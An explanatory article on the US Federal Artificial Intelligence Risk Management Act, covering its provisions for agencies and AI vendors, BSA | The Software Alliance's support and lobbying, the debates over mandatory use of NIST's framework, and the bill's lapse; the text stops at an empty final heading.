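# BSA | The Software Alliance and the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

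## What the bill would have required of agencies and their AI vendors

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act was a bill in the US Congress that would have required federal agencies and their AI vendors to follow an otherwise voluntary risk management framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, developed the framework. Senators Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced the bill as S. 3205 on November 2, 2023. Representative Ted Lieu (D-California) introduced the House companion, H.R. 6936, on January 10, 2024. Neither bill got past committee referral, according to LegiScan's *US HB6936* (2024), and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Lieu and two of the earlier cosponsors introduced a rewritten version, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence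 Risk Management Act of 2026*, on May 14, 2026.

BSA | The Software Alliance, the trade association of business software companies, backed the approach. In December 2023, its managing director, Kate Goodloe, called on Congress to pass a law under which NIST's framework would guide how the government uses and buys AI, Culhane (2023) reported in *House Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee Holds Hearing*. The association, now called the Business Software Alliance, says its work covers more than 20 markets in the US, Europe and Asia (BSA, 2025).

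BSA's members had a direct stake in the bill because it would have put duties on companies that sell AI to federal agencies, as well as on the agencies themselves. Victoria Espinel (2023), BSA's chief executive, listed Adobe, Box, Cisco, Databricks, DocuSign and IBM among the members in testimony to a House committee in October 2023. Kate Goodloe (2023) told a House subcommittee that agencies across the federal government use members' products.

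### The NIST framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a "voluntary" framework for trustworthy AI systems. It also ruled out any requirement to use particular products. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, a few weeks late. NIST says the work took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations.

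In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers organization-wide matters, such as who answers for AI risks, what training staff receive and what happens when a supplier's system fails. *Map* means writing down what a particular system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, in enough detail to decide whether to go ahead. *Measure* means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards for reliability, safety, security, privacy, bias and other traits. *Manage* means acting on the results, whether by fixing the system, watching it more closely or switching it off.

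NIST lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories under the four functions, and most of them describe outcomes rather than give instructions. A typical item says that the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. An organization can satisfy it by looking for bias and recording what it finds, however bad. NIST set no pass mark, and the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist." Users may choose which categories to apply, and each organization sets its own risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. Users can also write a *profile* that adapts the items to a particular setting, such as hiring or housing.

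This looseness suits voluntary guidance, but an agency legally required only to "use the AI RMF" could comply by doing almost anything. That is presumably why so much of the Act orders NIST and other central offices to write something firmer.

NIST is also revising the framework, which it still presents as voluntary, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, as the agency explains on its *AI RMF 1.0* page. The Act's definition of the framework covered the 2023 document "or any successor document," so agencies and vendors would have had to follow the revised version too.

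### The Act, provision by provision

Agencies had no general duty to use the AI RMF when Senators Moran and Warner introduced their bill. Moran argued in *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023) that companies already used NIST's guidelines and that agencies should do the same to protect the public. Warner wanted government AI to be fit for its purpose, extensively tested, and monitored throughout its life. In their summary of the bill, the senators named data security, misinformation and unaccountability as the risks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework*.

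Lieu's cosponsors in the House were Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marc Molinaro of New York. In *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Lieu called for a coordinated government response to fast-moving technology, and Beyer said he hoped other organizations would copy the government's standards. Workday, Microsoft and other companies endorsed both versions of the bill.

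The Senate's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023) and the House's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024) differ only in the year in the title, and both contain the same misprint about risks to "people and the plant." The Senate bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the House bill went to both the Oversight and Accountability Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Lieu's office described the bill as covering agencies and vendors, while Moran's summary mentioned only agencies, but the Senate text included the vendor duties from the start.

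The bill would first have required NIST to issue guidance, within a year of enactment, on building the AI RMF into agencies' risk management. NIST would have had to consult the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy, who oversees contracting policy across the government. Much of the guidance would have been ordinary support, including tools and practices, cybersecurity measures, recommended training for agencies that buy AI, and profiles for small businesses. But NIST would also have had to set minimum requirements for the profiles that agencies develop, which would have left agencies less free to pick and choose from the framework. It would also have had to write standards that a supplier "must attest to meet" before an agency head could buy AI from it.

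The attestation would have been the Act's strictest requirement for vendors, since a company that refused to sign one could not have sold to agencies. The standards had to address risks that could endanger people and the planet. They also had to be consistent with the AI RMF and with Circular A-119, the federal policy of preferring standards agreed in industry bodies to ones the government writes for itself. An attestation would still have been only the vendor's word, because the bill required no outside audit. The bill also set no penalty of its own for a false statement, though the general law on false claims against the government would presumably apply.

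NIST's guidance does not by itself bind other agencies, so the bill relied on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to them. Within 180 days of NIST's guidelines, OMB would have had to provide a template with recommended procedures and require agencies to incorporate both the framework and the guidelines. Each agency head would then have had to bring every AI policy and practice, from design through evaluation, into line with them. Agencies could have drawn on NIST's Playbook, a companion volume of suggested actions.

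The bill would have required the procurement administrator to draft contract language for agencies to use with AI suppliers. Suppliers would have had to take "certain actions" consistent with the framework, though the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024) that the bill doesn't specify those actions. They would also have had to provide "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and for many AI companies they are among the most valuable things they own. NIST's director would have decided what access was appropriate, which could have ranged from a test account to a copy of the model.

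The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the main rulebook for federal purchasing, would then have had a year from OMB's guidance to issue regulations. (The bill's text sets that start date, although Mayer Brown counts the year from enactment.) The regulations would have had to cover purchases of AI products and services, "to include risk-based compliance with the framework," and provide standard clauses for solicitations and contracts. "Risk-based" suggests lighter demands on a spelling checker than on a system that helps decide who gets housing, although the bill does not list risk levels.

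The bill also addressed the shortage of AI experts and tests. OMB would have had 180 days from enactment to start an initiative to lend AI expertise to agencies on request, including by hiring specialists from several disciplines. NIST would have had 90 days to review existing and forthcoming voluntary standards for testing AI that the government buys, and 90 more to bring interested parties together to write new ones. It would then have had to develop testing methods within a year, or sooner if the standards were ready, and keep them up to date.

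The same part of the Act would have required NIST to "monitor and review all" testing of AI acquisitions and advise agency heads on the risks of relevant purchases. Reviewing every test of every AI purchase across the government is large-scale operational work, very different from writing standards, and the bill authorized no money for it.

The bill would have required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study the framework's effect on agencies' use of AI. Within a year of enactment, and at least every three years after that, OMB would have had to report to Congress on agencies' conformity to the framework.

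The bill exempted national security systems only from the subsection with the NIST and OMB guidance, the contract language, the conformity duty and the reports. Federal law uses the term "national security systems" for systems involved in intelligence, military command, weapons and the like, and for those that handle classified information. Read literally, the bill still applied the acquisition regulations and the testing provisions to national security purchases. That may have been a drafting slip, since the acquisition regulations were to require compliance with the same framework.

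Several of the bill's deadlines depended on earlier ones. For example, suppose the president had signed it on July 1, 2024, and everyone had used all the time allowed.

| Latest date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | NIST | Finish the review of testing standards |
| December 28, 2024 | NIST | Convene stakeholders to write new testing standards |
| December 28, 2024 | OMB | Start the expertise initiative |
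| July 1, 2025 | NIST | Issue guidelines, with the standards for suppliers |
| July 1, 2025 | Comptroller General | Conduct the study of the framework's effect |
| July 1, 2025 | OMB | Send Congress the first report on conformity |
| December 28, 2025 | OMB | Require agencies to follow the framework and guidelines |
| December 28, 2026 | Acquisition council | Issue the contracting regulations |
| No date | Procurement administrator | Draft the contract language |
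| No date | Agency heads | Bring policies into line |

The Comptroller General's study and OMB's first report would both have been due six months before OMB had to instruct the agencies, so they would mostly have described voluntary use. Congress might not have received a report on the mandate itself until mid-2028.

### An example: screening benefit applications

A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy software that scores each application for likely eligibility and sends low-scoring ones to a slower manual check. The software clearly meets the Act's definition of AI, which comes from the 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. It is not a national security system. In this example, the bill is signed into law on July 1, 2024, and the agency plans to sign its contract in early 2026.

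By then NIST would have published its guidelines, so the agency would know what a supplier had to attest to and the minimum its own profile had to contain. NIST would also have had to review the testing of this purchase and advise the head of the agency if it saw risks to applicants. OMB's instruction would have been in force for a few weeks, and the agency would have a template to work from. If nobody on its staff could judge the vendor's test results, the agency could ask OMB's initiative for someone who could.

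The vendor would have to sign the attestation before the agency could buy. The contract would then require the vendor to take the actions specified in the procurement administrator's draft language, and to open its data and model for testing to the extent NIST had defined. The acquisition council's standard clauses would not be due until the end of 2026, so the agency would depend on that draft, which had no deadline and might not exist.

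The agency would do most of the work. Under a profile that drew on the AI RMF, it would record the software's purpose, how a wrong score harms an applicant, and which officials can overrule the software. It would also consider whether a method without AI would work. It would test the software under conditions similar to those in its own offices, check for bias, and give applicants a way to report problems and appeal. After launch, it would keep monitoring the software and have plans for switching it off and for handling a failure on the vendor's side.

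Suppose tests show that the software wrongly sends 4 percent of eligible applicants to the slow queue when they apply in English and 11 percent when they apply in Spanish (the figures are invented). The framework requires the agency to measure such a gap, record it and decide how to respond. The AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to the agency, so the agency decides whether 11 percent is too high. NIST could have set a limit in its supplier standards or in the minimum requirements for profiles, but the Act did not require it to.

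If the agency had signed the contract in spring 2025, before NIST's guidelines were due, the vendor would probably have had no obligations under the Act. The agency would still have had to bring its use of the software into compliance once OMB issued its instruction, but it would have needed the vendor's voluntary cooperation or a new contract to see the model or the training data.

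## What BSA said in support, and how directly it named the bill

BSA asked Congress for a law much like the Act, and its lobbyists listed the Act among the bills they worked on. But no BSA statement endorsing the Act by name has surfaced. BSA was arguing for making the AI RMF part of federal procurement before the bill existed, and its argument changed little between July 2023 and April 2024.

### The statements in order

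On July 27, 2023, three months before the Act was introduced, BSA published *Momentum Builds in Congress for Using NIST AI RMF in Procurement*. In it, Shaundra Watson, a senior policy director, wrote that BSA "supports these efforts," referring to two proposals. Senator Moran had offered an amendment to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, that would have required agencies to apply the framework when they bought or used AI in certain high-risk cases. Representatives Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens, all Democrats, had written to the Biden administration urging OMB to require the framework of both agencies and vendors. Moran and Lieu later led the Senate and House versions of the Act, so BSA had backed an earlier attempt by each of them.

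Watson supported using the framework in procurement only for high-risk uses, which the post names as decisions to deny someone housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public places. Watson considered software that filters background noise out of a video call, or helps someone find a recently opened file, to be low-risk and to need no further accountability measures.

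BSA also hosted a Capitol Hill briefing that same week, where representatives of member companies described the AI RMF as a foundational guide. In September 2023, Espinel thanked a Senate subcommittee for asking BSA how its members were putting the framework into practice.

Goodloe testified before a subcommittee of House Oversight on December 6, 2023, about five weeks after Moran and Warner introduced the Act. House Oversight was one of the two committees that would receive the House bill the following month. In written testimony, Goodloe noted "growing interest within Congress" in building procurement rules on the AI RMF and said BSA supported these efforts, but the footnote cites Watson's July post, not the Act. Goodloe's spoken request was more direct. Makenzie Holland (2023), in *AI Can Be Used to Enhance Federal Procurement*, quoted Goodloe as asking for a law to make sure that the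 framework "guides the government's use and procurement of AI systems." That wording has no high-risk limit, though "guides" is weaker than the Act's "require."

In April 2024 BSA issued a global document, "AI Policy Solutions," in which it called for basing federal procurement rules on the NIST framework, as Charlie Mitchell (2024) reported in *BSA Emphasizes the Role of NIST Framework for AI Procurement Rules*. In BSA's web version, "Implement the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" is the first of four items on government use of AI. The item doesn't mention a statute, so either an OMB memo or an act of Congress could have satisfied it.

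### BSA's reasons

Most of Goodloe's argument was about consistency. In the testimony, Goodloe counted at least six efforts to revise the rules for selling technology to the government. They included OMB's AI guidance, an overhaul of FedRAMP (the government's security approval program for cloud services), three sets of acquisition rules and new Defense Department cybersecurity requirements. Each seemed to be proceeding without regard to the others. A single change to the contracting rules can force a company to revisit its contracts and even how it provides and maintains its product. Goodloe warned that the combined changes could push out vendors the government relies on. By February 2024, when BSA published *Year of Action* (2024), its count had risen to eight.

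The AI RMF was supposed to help by giving everyone a common approach and a "common language." If an agency and its supplier both organize their work around the framework, the supplier's test records should contain information the agency is already looking for. A second agency buying the same product could use much of the same paperwork. According to BSA, Goodloe recommended at the hearing that the framework be "the anchor" of how agencies use and buy AI, so that they would coordinate how they manage risks. Agencies would save effort too, so the obvious convenience to vendors doesn't make the argument wrong.

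Watson and Goodloe both argued that using the framework in procurement would help make the US government a "market leader on responsible AI," but neither explained how the rest of the market would follow. Chandler Morse of Workday, a BSA member, came closer in a statement that Sen. Jerry Moran's office published with the bill. Morse said that by using its buying power, the government would send a message to the private sector and build trust in AI.

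Watson also wanted to hold federal contractors to the same standard as agencies. Trade associations seldom ask for new duties on their own members, but these were familiar. BSA had published its own AI risk framework in 2021, after working with member companies for a year. Watson found "significant alignment" between it and NIST's framework. Both encourage organizations to consult a range of people, assign responsibility for risks, evaluate fairness and bias, collect feedback after release and plan for incidents. A member that already followed BSA's framework would presumably have had less to change than a competitor that followed none.

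Another reason Goodloe wanted a risk management process rather than a fixed list of product requirements was that AI and the threats to it change quickly, so a list can soon be out of date. A repeatable process lets the organization look for new risks throughout a system's life. Goodloe cited NIST's cybersecurity framework, which agencies have had to use since 2017, as a precedent. A process is also easier for a vendor to accept than a pass mark, which BSA did not ask Congress for.

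BSA's main argument for a statute was that it would last. President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, with tasks for more than 40 federal entities. BSA liked much of it, including its promotion of the AI RMF. But Goodloe told the subcommittee that Congress still needed to act, because it could create "durable and consistent rules" for how the whole government uses and buys AI. A later president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

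### What BSA disliked in OMB's draft guidance

The executive order directed OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB published a draft on November 1, 2023, the day before the Senate bill was introduced. The draft required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and write an AI strategy. It also set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, including AI bought from private companies. Holland reported that the draft built on the AI RMF but didn't require agencies to follow it, as a statute would have done.

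Goodloe approved of the draft's focus on risk and of the chief AI officers, but objected to how much it left to individual agencies. The draft directed agencies to include "tailored risk management requirements" in contracts, which could have meant different terms from each agency for the same software. BSA wanted standard procurement requirements across the government and uniform definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, centered on consequential decisions about individuals. It "strongly" recommended basing the minimum practices on the AI RMF to avoid what Goodloe called a fragmented approach to AI governance.

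Goodloe also asked for more time for agencies to comply. The draft gave them until August 1, 2024, nine months after its release, to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI system concerned. The testimony recommends that an agency's impact assessment reflect its role in obtaining and using a system, since an agency that buys finished software knows less about it than the company that built it. BSA also asked OMB to revise the documentation requirements to account for privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property.

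BSA filed separate comments with OMB the same week, which it said stressed coordination across agencies and the importance of risk management. BSA's members sell commercially available products, and Goodloe also told the subcommittee that OMB should encourage agencies to buy such products, which are easier to update and often cheaper than products made specially for the government.

### A separate request for rules on private companies

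Throughout this period, BSA also wanted a second AI bill, which is easily confused with the first because both involve risk management and high-risk uses. Goodloe asked Congress to regulate companies that develop or use high-risk AI, whether or not they sell to the government. They would have to set up risk management programs, carry out annual impact assessments of their high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they had done so. In BSA's sense, an impact assessment identifies a particular system's risks and records what the company did to reduce them.

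The Act would have imposed duties on companies only through federal contracts, so it would not have covered a bank using AI to decide on its customers' loans. Under BSA's second request, both the bank and the software's developer would have had obligations.

BSA seems to have put more public effort into the rules for private companies. In December 2023 Craig Albright, its head of US government relations, said that bills on AI bias and on risk and impact assessments were probably where the two chambers, controlled by different parties, could most easily agree, according to Politico Pro's *BSA VP US Government Relations Craig Albright Talks 2024 Predictions* (2023). The announcement of BSA's 2024 agenda calls for mandatory impact assessments and clearer rules for government technology, but doesn't mention the Act or the AI RMF. Axios' *BSA The Software Alliance's 2024 plans* (2024) reports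 that BSA staff had spent recent weeks meeting members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee about AI and privacy; neither committee had the Act before it.

Even BSA's first US procurement agenda did not include the framework among its four main priorities. BSA (2023) announced the agenda on October 30, three days before the Senate bill was introduced. The priorities were spreading government computing across several cloud providers, buying commercial software, streamlining security certifications and funding modernization.

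### The evidence for an endorsement by name

BSA is not among the endorsers listed by the bill's sponsors. Moran's office published seven supporting statements with the Senate bill. Three came from BSA members: Workday, Microsoft and Okta. The others came from the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, another industry group. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu listed the same seven supporters in January 2024. Senator Mark Warner's office published a shorter list, without Workday or Microsoft, in *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023). His office's one-page summary of the bill lists no supporters.

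Representatives of member companies, none of whom spoke for BSA, differed in how strongly they supported the bill. Okta's Michael Clauser applauded it for providing the authority to require software vendors, as well as agencies, to follow the framework. Morse urged Congress to adopt it. Microsoft's Fred Humphries praised the idea of the government using a recognized framework and said he looked forward to working with the sponsors, a friendly statement that commits Microsoft to little.

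By January 2024, "industry groups and academics" were pushing for the measure, according to Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024). They argued that government should set a good example and standardize how it reduces risk. These arguments closely match BSA's, but they would also fit the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, whose statement for the sponsors was about standardizing risk management.

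Lobbying disclosures provide the only direct link between BSA and the Act. Organizations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter on the issues they raised. BSA's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which Anne O. Riser signed on April 22, 2024, lists S. 3205 and H.R. 6936 by number and title among its AI issues. That part of the report names four lobbyists, including Albright and Jessica Salmoiraghi, who handled procurement policy. BSA listed both bills again in the *Lobbying Report* (2025) it filed with the US Senate the following January, after the Congress considering them had ended. ProPublica's *Lobbying by BSA, The Software Alliance* also lists both bills, in a record of lobbying for BSA by different people, probably an outside firm.

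These reports show that BSA's lobbyists worked on the Act, but not what they asked for. The form has no space for a position, and lobbyists must list the bills they oppose or want to amend as well as those they support. Given Watson's post and Goodloe's testimony, BSA is unlikely to have lobbied against the Act, though it may well have asked for changes.

BSA commented on other AI bills by name. BSA's *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023), published on November 15, less than two weeks after the Senate version of the Act appeared, welcomed a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would require developers and users of AI to assess high-risk systems. However, BSA promised to help pass "meaningful legislation" rather than that bill in particular. Politico Pro's *BSA Offers Perspectives on Senate AI* (2024) counted BSA among the supporters of the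 CREATE AI Act, which would fund computing resources for academic researchers. BSA's *Committee Action on AI Builds on Efforts to Date* (2024), published that July, backed proposals on those resources and on the government's AI Safety Institute, and repeated BSA's request for impact assessments. It does not mention the Act, but the omission means little because the statement was about bills before a committee that was not handling the Act.

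| Date | BSA document | Backs the AI RMF for federal buying | Names the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27, 2023 | Watson's post for BSA | Yes | No (written before the Act) |
| October 30, 2023 | Procurement agenda announcement, BSA | No | No (written before the Act) |
| November 15, 2023 | Statement on the Thune–Klobuchar bill, BSA | No | No |
| December 6, 2023 | Written testimony, Goodloe | Yes | No |
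| December 2023 | Post about the hearing, BSA | Yes | No |
| February 5, 2024 | 2024 agenda announcement, BSA | No | No |
| April 2024 | "AI Policy Solutions," BSA | Yes | Not in its procurement items |
| April 22, 2024 | *Lobbying Report* | States no position | Yes, both versions |
| July 30, 2024 | Statement on Senate Commerce bills, BSA | No | No |
| January 21, 2025 | *Lobbying Report* | States no position | Yes, both versions |

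BSA is best described as supporting the Act's approach rather than the Act itself, because the Act differed from what BSA had asked for. Some provisions suited BSA well. Standard contract clauses would have addressed the complaint about agency-by-agency terms, and agencies would have had about 18 months before OMB's instruction was due, twice as long as OMB's draft allowed. But BSA usually spoke of high-risk uses, while the Act covered agencies' AI in general and left "risk-based compliance" for regulators to work out. BSA had also raised concerns about trade secrets over documentation alone, so its members almost certainly cared about the Act's clause on access to vendors' data and models.

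## The arguments over making the framework mandatory

The Act drew endorsements and a few reservations, but no organized opposition has surfaced. That may not mean much, since no committee took up the bill, so companies that disliked it had little reason to spend money fighting it. The best skeptical arguments come from people who favored the bill or who wrote about AI rules in general without mentioning it. The disagreements are mainly over whether flexible guidance can serve as a contract condition, how much AI the requirement should cover, and who would pay.

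### Flexible guidance as a contract condition

Supporters cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST also wrote as voluntary guidance and which federal agencies have had to use since 2017. Companies and governments around the world still use it by choice, as Goodloe told the House subcommittee, so the mandate for agencies doesn't seem to have discouraged voluntary use.

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), Matthew Schoemaker, an Air Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined what happened when the government put cybersecurity rules into contracts, and considered it a strong example for AI to follow. The government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and companies that change their processes to win that money often use the same processes for their commercial customers. BSA's claim that procurement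 would make the government a market leader leaves out this step. However, AI contracts were only $3.3 billion in 2022, less than half a percent of the total, so the government probably had modest leverage over companies that sell it nothing but AI.

The precedent is also weaker for vendors than for agencies, because the 2017 duty that Goodloe cited applied to agencies. In Schoemaker's account, the rules that bound suppliers grew out of the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and were much more specific. NIST sorted government systems into low, moderate and high impact, set minimum requirements in 17 areas of security, and published a catalog of controls. An inspector can check whether a company requires its staff to log in with a second proof of identity, but would find it harder to fail a company on one of the AI RMF's open-ended items.

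Schoemaker concluded that NIST would have to revise the AI RMF, or write a new standards document with mandatory requirements and a means of assessment, before the government could require agencies and suppliers to follow it. The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Lieu co-led, similarly wrote in its 2024 report that the AI RMF "is not a standards document", and it recommended that NIST develop more voluntary guidance for agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

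Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another technology trade association, told senators in September 2023 that regulation could not be effective without specific standards for tasks such as measuring and evaluating models. But the council had also encouraged the Biden administration to explore putting the AI RMF into federal contracts, according to Strayer's statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600*. At the same hearing, Espinel praised the framework's flexibility and backed its use in procurement. Espinel also said BSA did not think the framework was sufficient for companies in high-risk situations, so it had separately requested a law on private companies.

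The skeptics are right about the framework as NIST published it, but the Act would have directed NIST to write firmer requirements. Russell Harrison of IEEE-USA expected a mandate to give agencies "a useful checklist," according to the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran, although NIST had said the framework was not a checklist. The Act's success as a contract condition would therefore have depended on how specific NIST was willing to make the requirements.

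Lieu's 2026 version goes further. In the draft on file with the U.S. Congress, NIST would write federal standards with minimum requirements for AI that agencies and their contractors operate. The Secretary of Commerce would then issue them under the law that already governs binding federal cybersecurity standards. Where practicable, the standards would have to "enable conformity assessment," meaning that someone could check whether a system meets them. NIST's director would decide when the standards were ready and would have no deadline.

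### Checking what vendors claim

The Defense Department at first let suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many required controls, including some of the most basic. The department responded with three levels of assessment. Suppliers still assessed themselves at the lowest level. At the middle level, officials reviewed the supplier's security plan and interviewed the company, and at the highest level they inspected its systems on site.

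Compliance remained poor. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed to comply but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. A survey is a rough measure, but a Defense Department report on audits of 117 suppliers that year also identified hundreds of unmet requirements.

The Act relied on supplier attestation as well. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed attestation among the bill's improvements to security, but noted that the bill specified no enforcement mechanism and that enforcement might fall to procurement offices. This assessment seems too generous to attestation, given the Defense Department's experience. The clause giving agencies access to data and models for testing was a better safeguard, but an agency can only use that access if it has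 people who know how to test AI.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, supported the Act partly for that reason. In a statement released by Sen. Jerry Moran's office, Narayanan said that evaluating AI is complex and that "expertise is often lacking in government," even though agencies use AI for consequential decisions. Narayanan thought the Act would improve agencies' expertise and their ability to evaluate systems. A skeptic could argue from the same lack of expertise that a mandate would mostly produce paperwork, because officials who can't evaluate AI can't tell a careful risk assessment from one that is merely well formatted.

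The defense rules again give the skeptic some support. Suppliers had to meet the cybersecurity requirements by 2017, but according to Schoemaker the department did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020. Three years later, its inspector general found that staff still weren't consistently completing it. Schoemaker recommended that the government provide mandatory AI training and have it running before enforcement begins.

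The Act had the order about right, since OMB's initiative to lend experts and NIST's training recommendations would both have come well before the contracting regulations. But NIST could only have recommended training. The 2026 version keeps the training recommendations but drops the initiative to lend experts, the provision that most directly addressed Narayanan's concern.

Outside auditors could make up for some of the missing expertise. The Defense Department planned to have private auditors inspect most suppliers before they could win contracts. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that this would let private firms decide who was qualified to bid. After 850 public comments, the department dropped outside auditors from 65 percent of the cases. FedRAMP, the approval program for cloud services, has had less trouble. Under that program, a private auditor examines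 one product and reports on it, and the government decides whether to approve it.

Schoemaker recommended audits only for riskier systems and thought AI would suit the FedRAMP model, because an auditor could look at a single product instead of a whole company. Auditing a single product is a plausible way to check whether a system is accurate or biased, but it works less well for the AI RMF as a whole, since an auditor would have to look beyond the product to check the organization-wide items under Govern.

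### All AI or only high-risk uses

BSA usually asked for a duty limited to high-risk uses. The text of the Act on file with the U.S. Congress had no such limit and exempted only national security systems.

BSA's examples included the noise filter on a video call, which it considered low-risk, and a tool for screening housing applicants. The filter is often a trained model that predicts which sounds are speech, so it would probably meet the Act's definition of AI. Its vendor would then have had to sign an attestation before an agency could buy it, just as the screening tool's vendor would, despite the lower risk.

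Regulators could have used the Act's call for "risk-based compliance" to narrow the gap, perhaps by requiring only a signed short form for the noise filter. The 2026 version omits that phrase and covers any software that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, so the entire video-calling program would count.

Part of the argument for a narrow duty is that a broad one would waste effort. Schoemaker wrote that managing all risks with the same care is neither efficient nor effective, because strict rules everywhere waste effort and minimal rules everywhere leave the serious risks uncovered. Strayer wanted the government to limit itself to critical risks in specific uses. Goodloe said policy should encourage low-risk uses, including AI tools that can cut the response to a cyberattack from days to seconds. If compliance work delayed the purchase of such a tool, the agency would be less secure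 in the meantime.

A supporter of the broad duty can reply that somebody first has to find out which uses are high-risk, and that the framework helps do this. Schoemaker argued that if agencies had to map and measure their systems' risks, they could sort the systems into categories. Okta's Michael Clauser, in the statement for Moran, called the framework useful for "low- and high-impact AI models alike." Uses also change after purchase. An agency might buy a chatbot to summarize meetings and discover a year later that caseworkers are using it to draft benefit denials. A rule based only on the intended use at purchase would not account for this change.

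BSA's idea of high risk centers on consequential decisions about individuals. That fits credit and housing well, but it doesn't obviously cover AI that operates a dam's floodgates, which could kill people without making a decision about any of them.

The Act could have settled much of this disagreement by following the 2002 cybersecurity law, which directed NIST to define risk categories, recommend which systems belonged in each, and set minimum requirements for each. The Act contained no such instruction. Schoemaker thought even OMB's two categories, for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, were too few, because they would put a sorting arm on an assembly line under the same rules as the AI that guides a missile. The European Union's AI Act has four levels of risk. With similar levels, the federal Act could have covered the noise filter while requiring almost nothing of its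 vendor, and BSA would have had most of what it wanted.

R Street argued that the Act's blanket exception for national security systems made it too narrow and might harm security, since those systems often handle sensitive or classified information. It recommended an internal audit or compliance requirement for the agencies that run them. The 2026 version keeps the exception but directs NIST to study whether other agencies could adopt risk management practices from national security systems.

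### Who would pay

R Street's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024) rated the bill "cyber positive", but R Street's fuller analysis also contains the clearest published objection on cost. It said that vendors would probably have had to spend money on new policies and procedures, and that smaller ones without the resources to comply might have been unable to compete with larger rivals. Mayer Brown warned that vendors would need to develop such policies quickly or risk losing eligibility for AI contracts. Neither estimated the cost, understandably, since the bill didn't say what vendors would have to do.

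The defense rules give a rough idea of the potential cost. According to Defense Department estimates reported by Schoemaker, a supplier pays about $14,300 a year to assess its own cybersecurity and $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. Certifying almost all of the more than 80,000 companies involved would add about $1.8 billion a year. The estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, and AI assessments could cost more or less.

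Costs like these burden small firms most because they aren't much lower for smaller contracts. A $37,000 certification would cost a vendor with $500,000 in federal sales 7.4 percent of those sales, but a vendor with $500 million in federal sales less than 0.01 percent.

The Act would have softened this a little by having NIST write profiles for small businesses. Harrison argued that a mandate would not interfere with competitiveness, because it would clarify how to comply. Standard contract terms might even have helped small vendors more than large ones, since small companies have fewer lawyers to handle different terms from each agency.

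The industry may have supported a mandate out of self-interest, since a mandate favors companies that already do what it requires. No critic appears to have published this argument against BSA, and it is inferred here from what BSA and its members said about themselves. Workday's Chandler Morse called the company an "early adopter" of the framework. Espinel told the U.S. Senate hearing that many BSA members had "very extensive risk management programs." These companies had already done much of the work that a new competitor would have had to start from scratch.

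BSA's arguments may still have been sincere. Companies that adopted the framework voluntarily presumably thought it worked, and would have had the same reason to recommend it to the government. The advantage also had limits, because the Act's clause on access to data and models would have mattered most to companies with valuable models to protect.

Vendors would probably have passed some of their costs on to agencies through higher prices, so taxpayers would have paid part of them. The 2026 version contains no supplier attestation, which removes one burden from vendors of every size. But it also drops the small-business profiles, and meeting its minimum requirements could cost a small contractor far more than signing an attestation would have.

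## What happened to the bill and to federal rules on buying AI

The Act did not advance in the Congress where it was first introduced. Congressional records list no action on the Senate bill after its introduction and referral on November 2, 2023, and Warner remained the only cosponsor. There is no known hearing on either version, and the record for the House bill shows no roll call votes. Both bills expired on January 3, 2025.

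### A rival bill in the Senate

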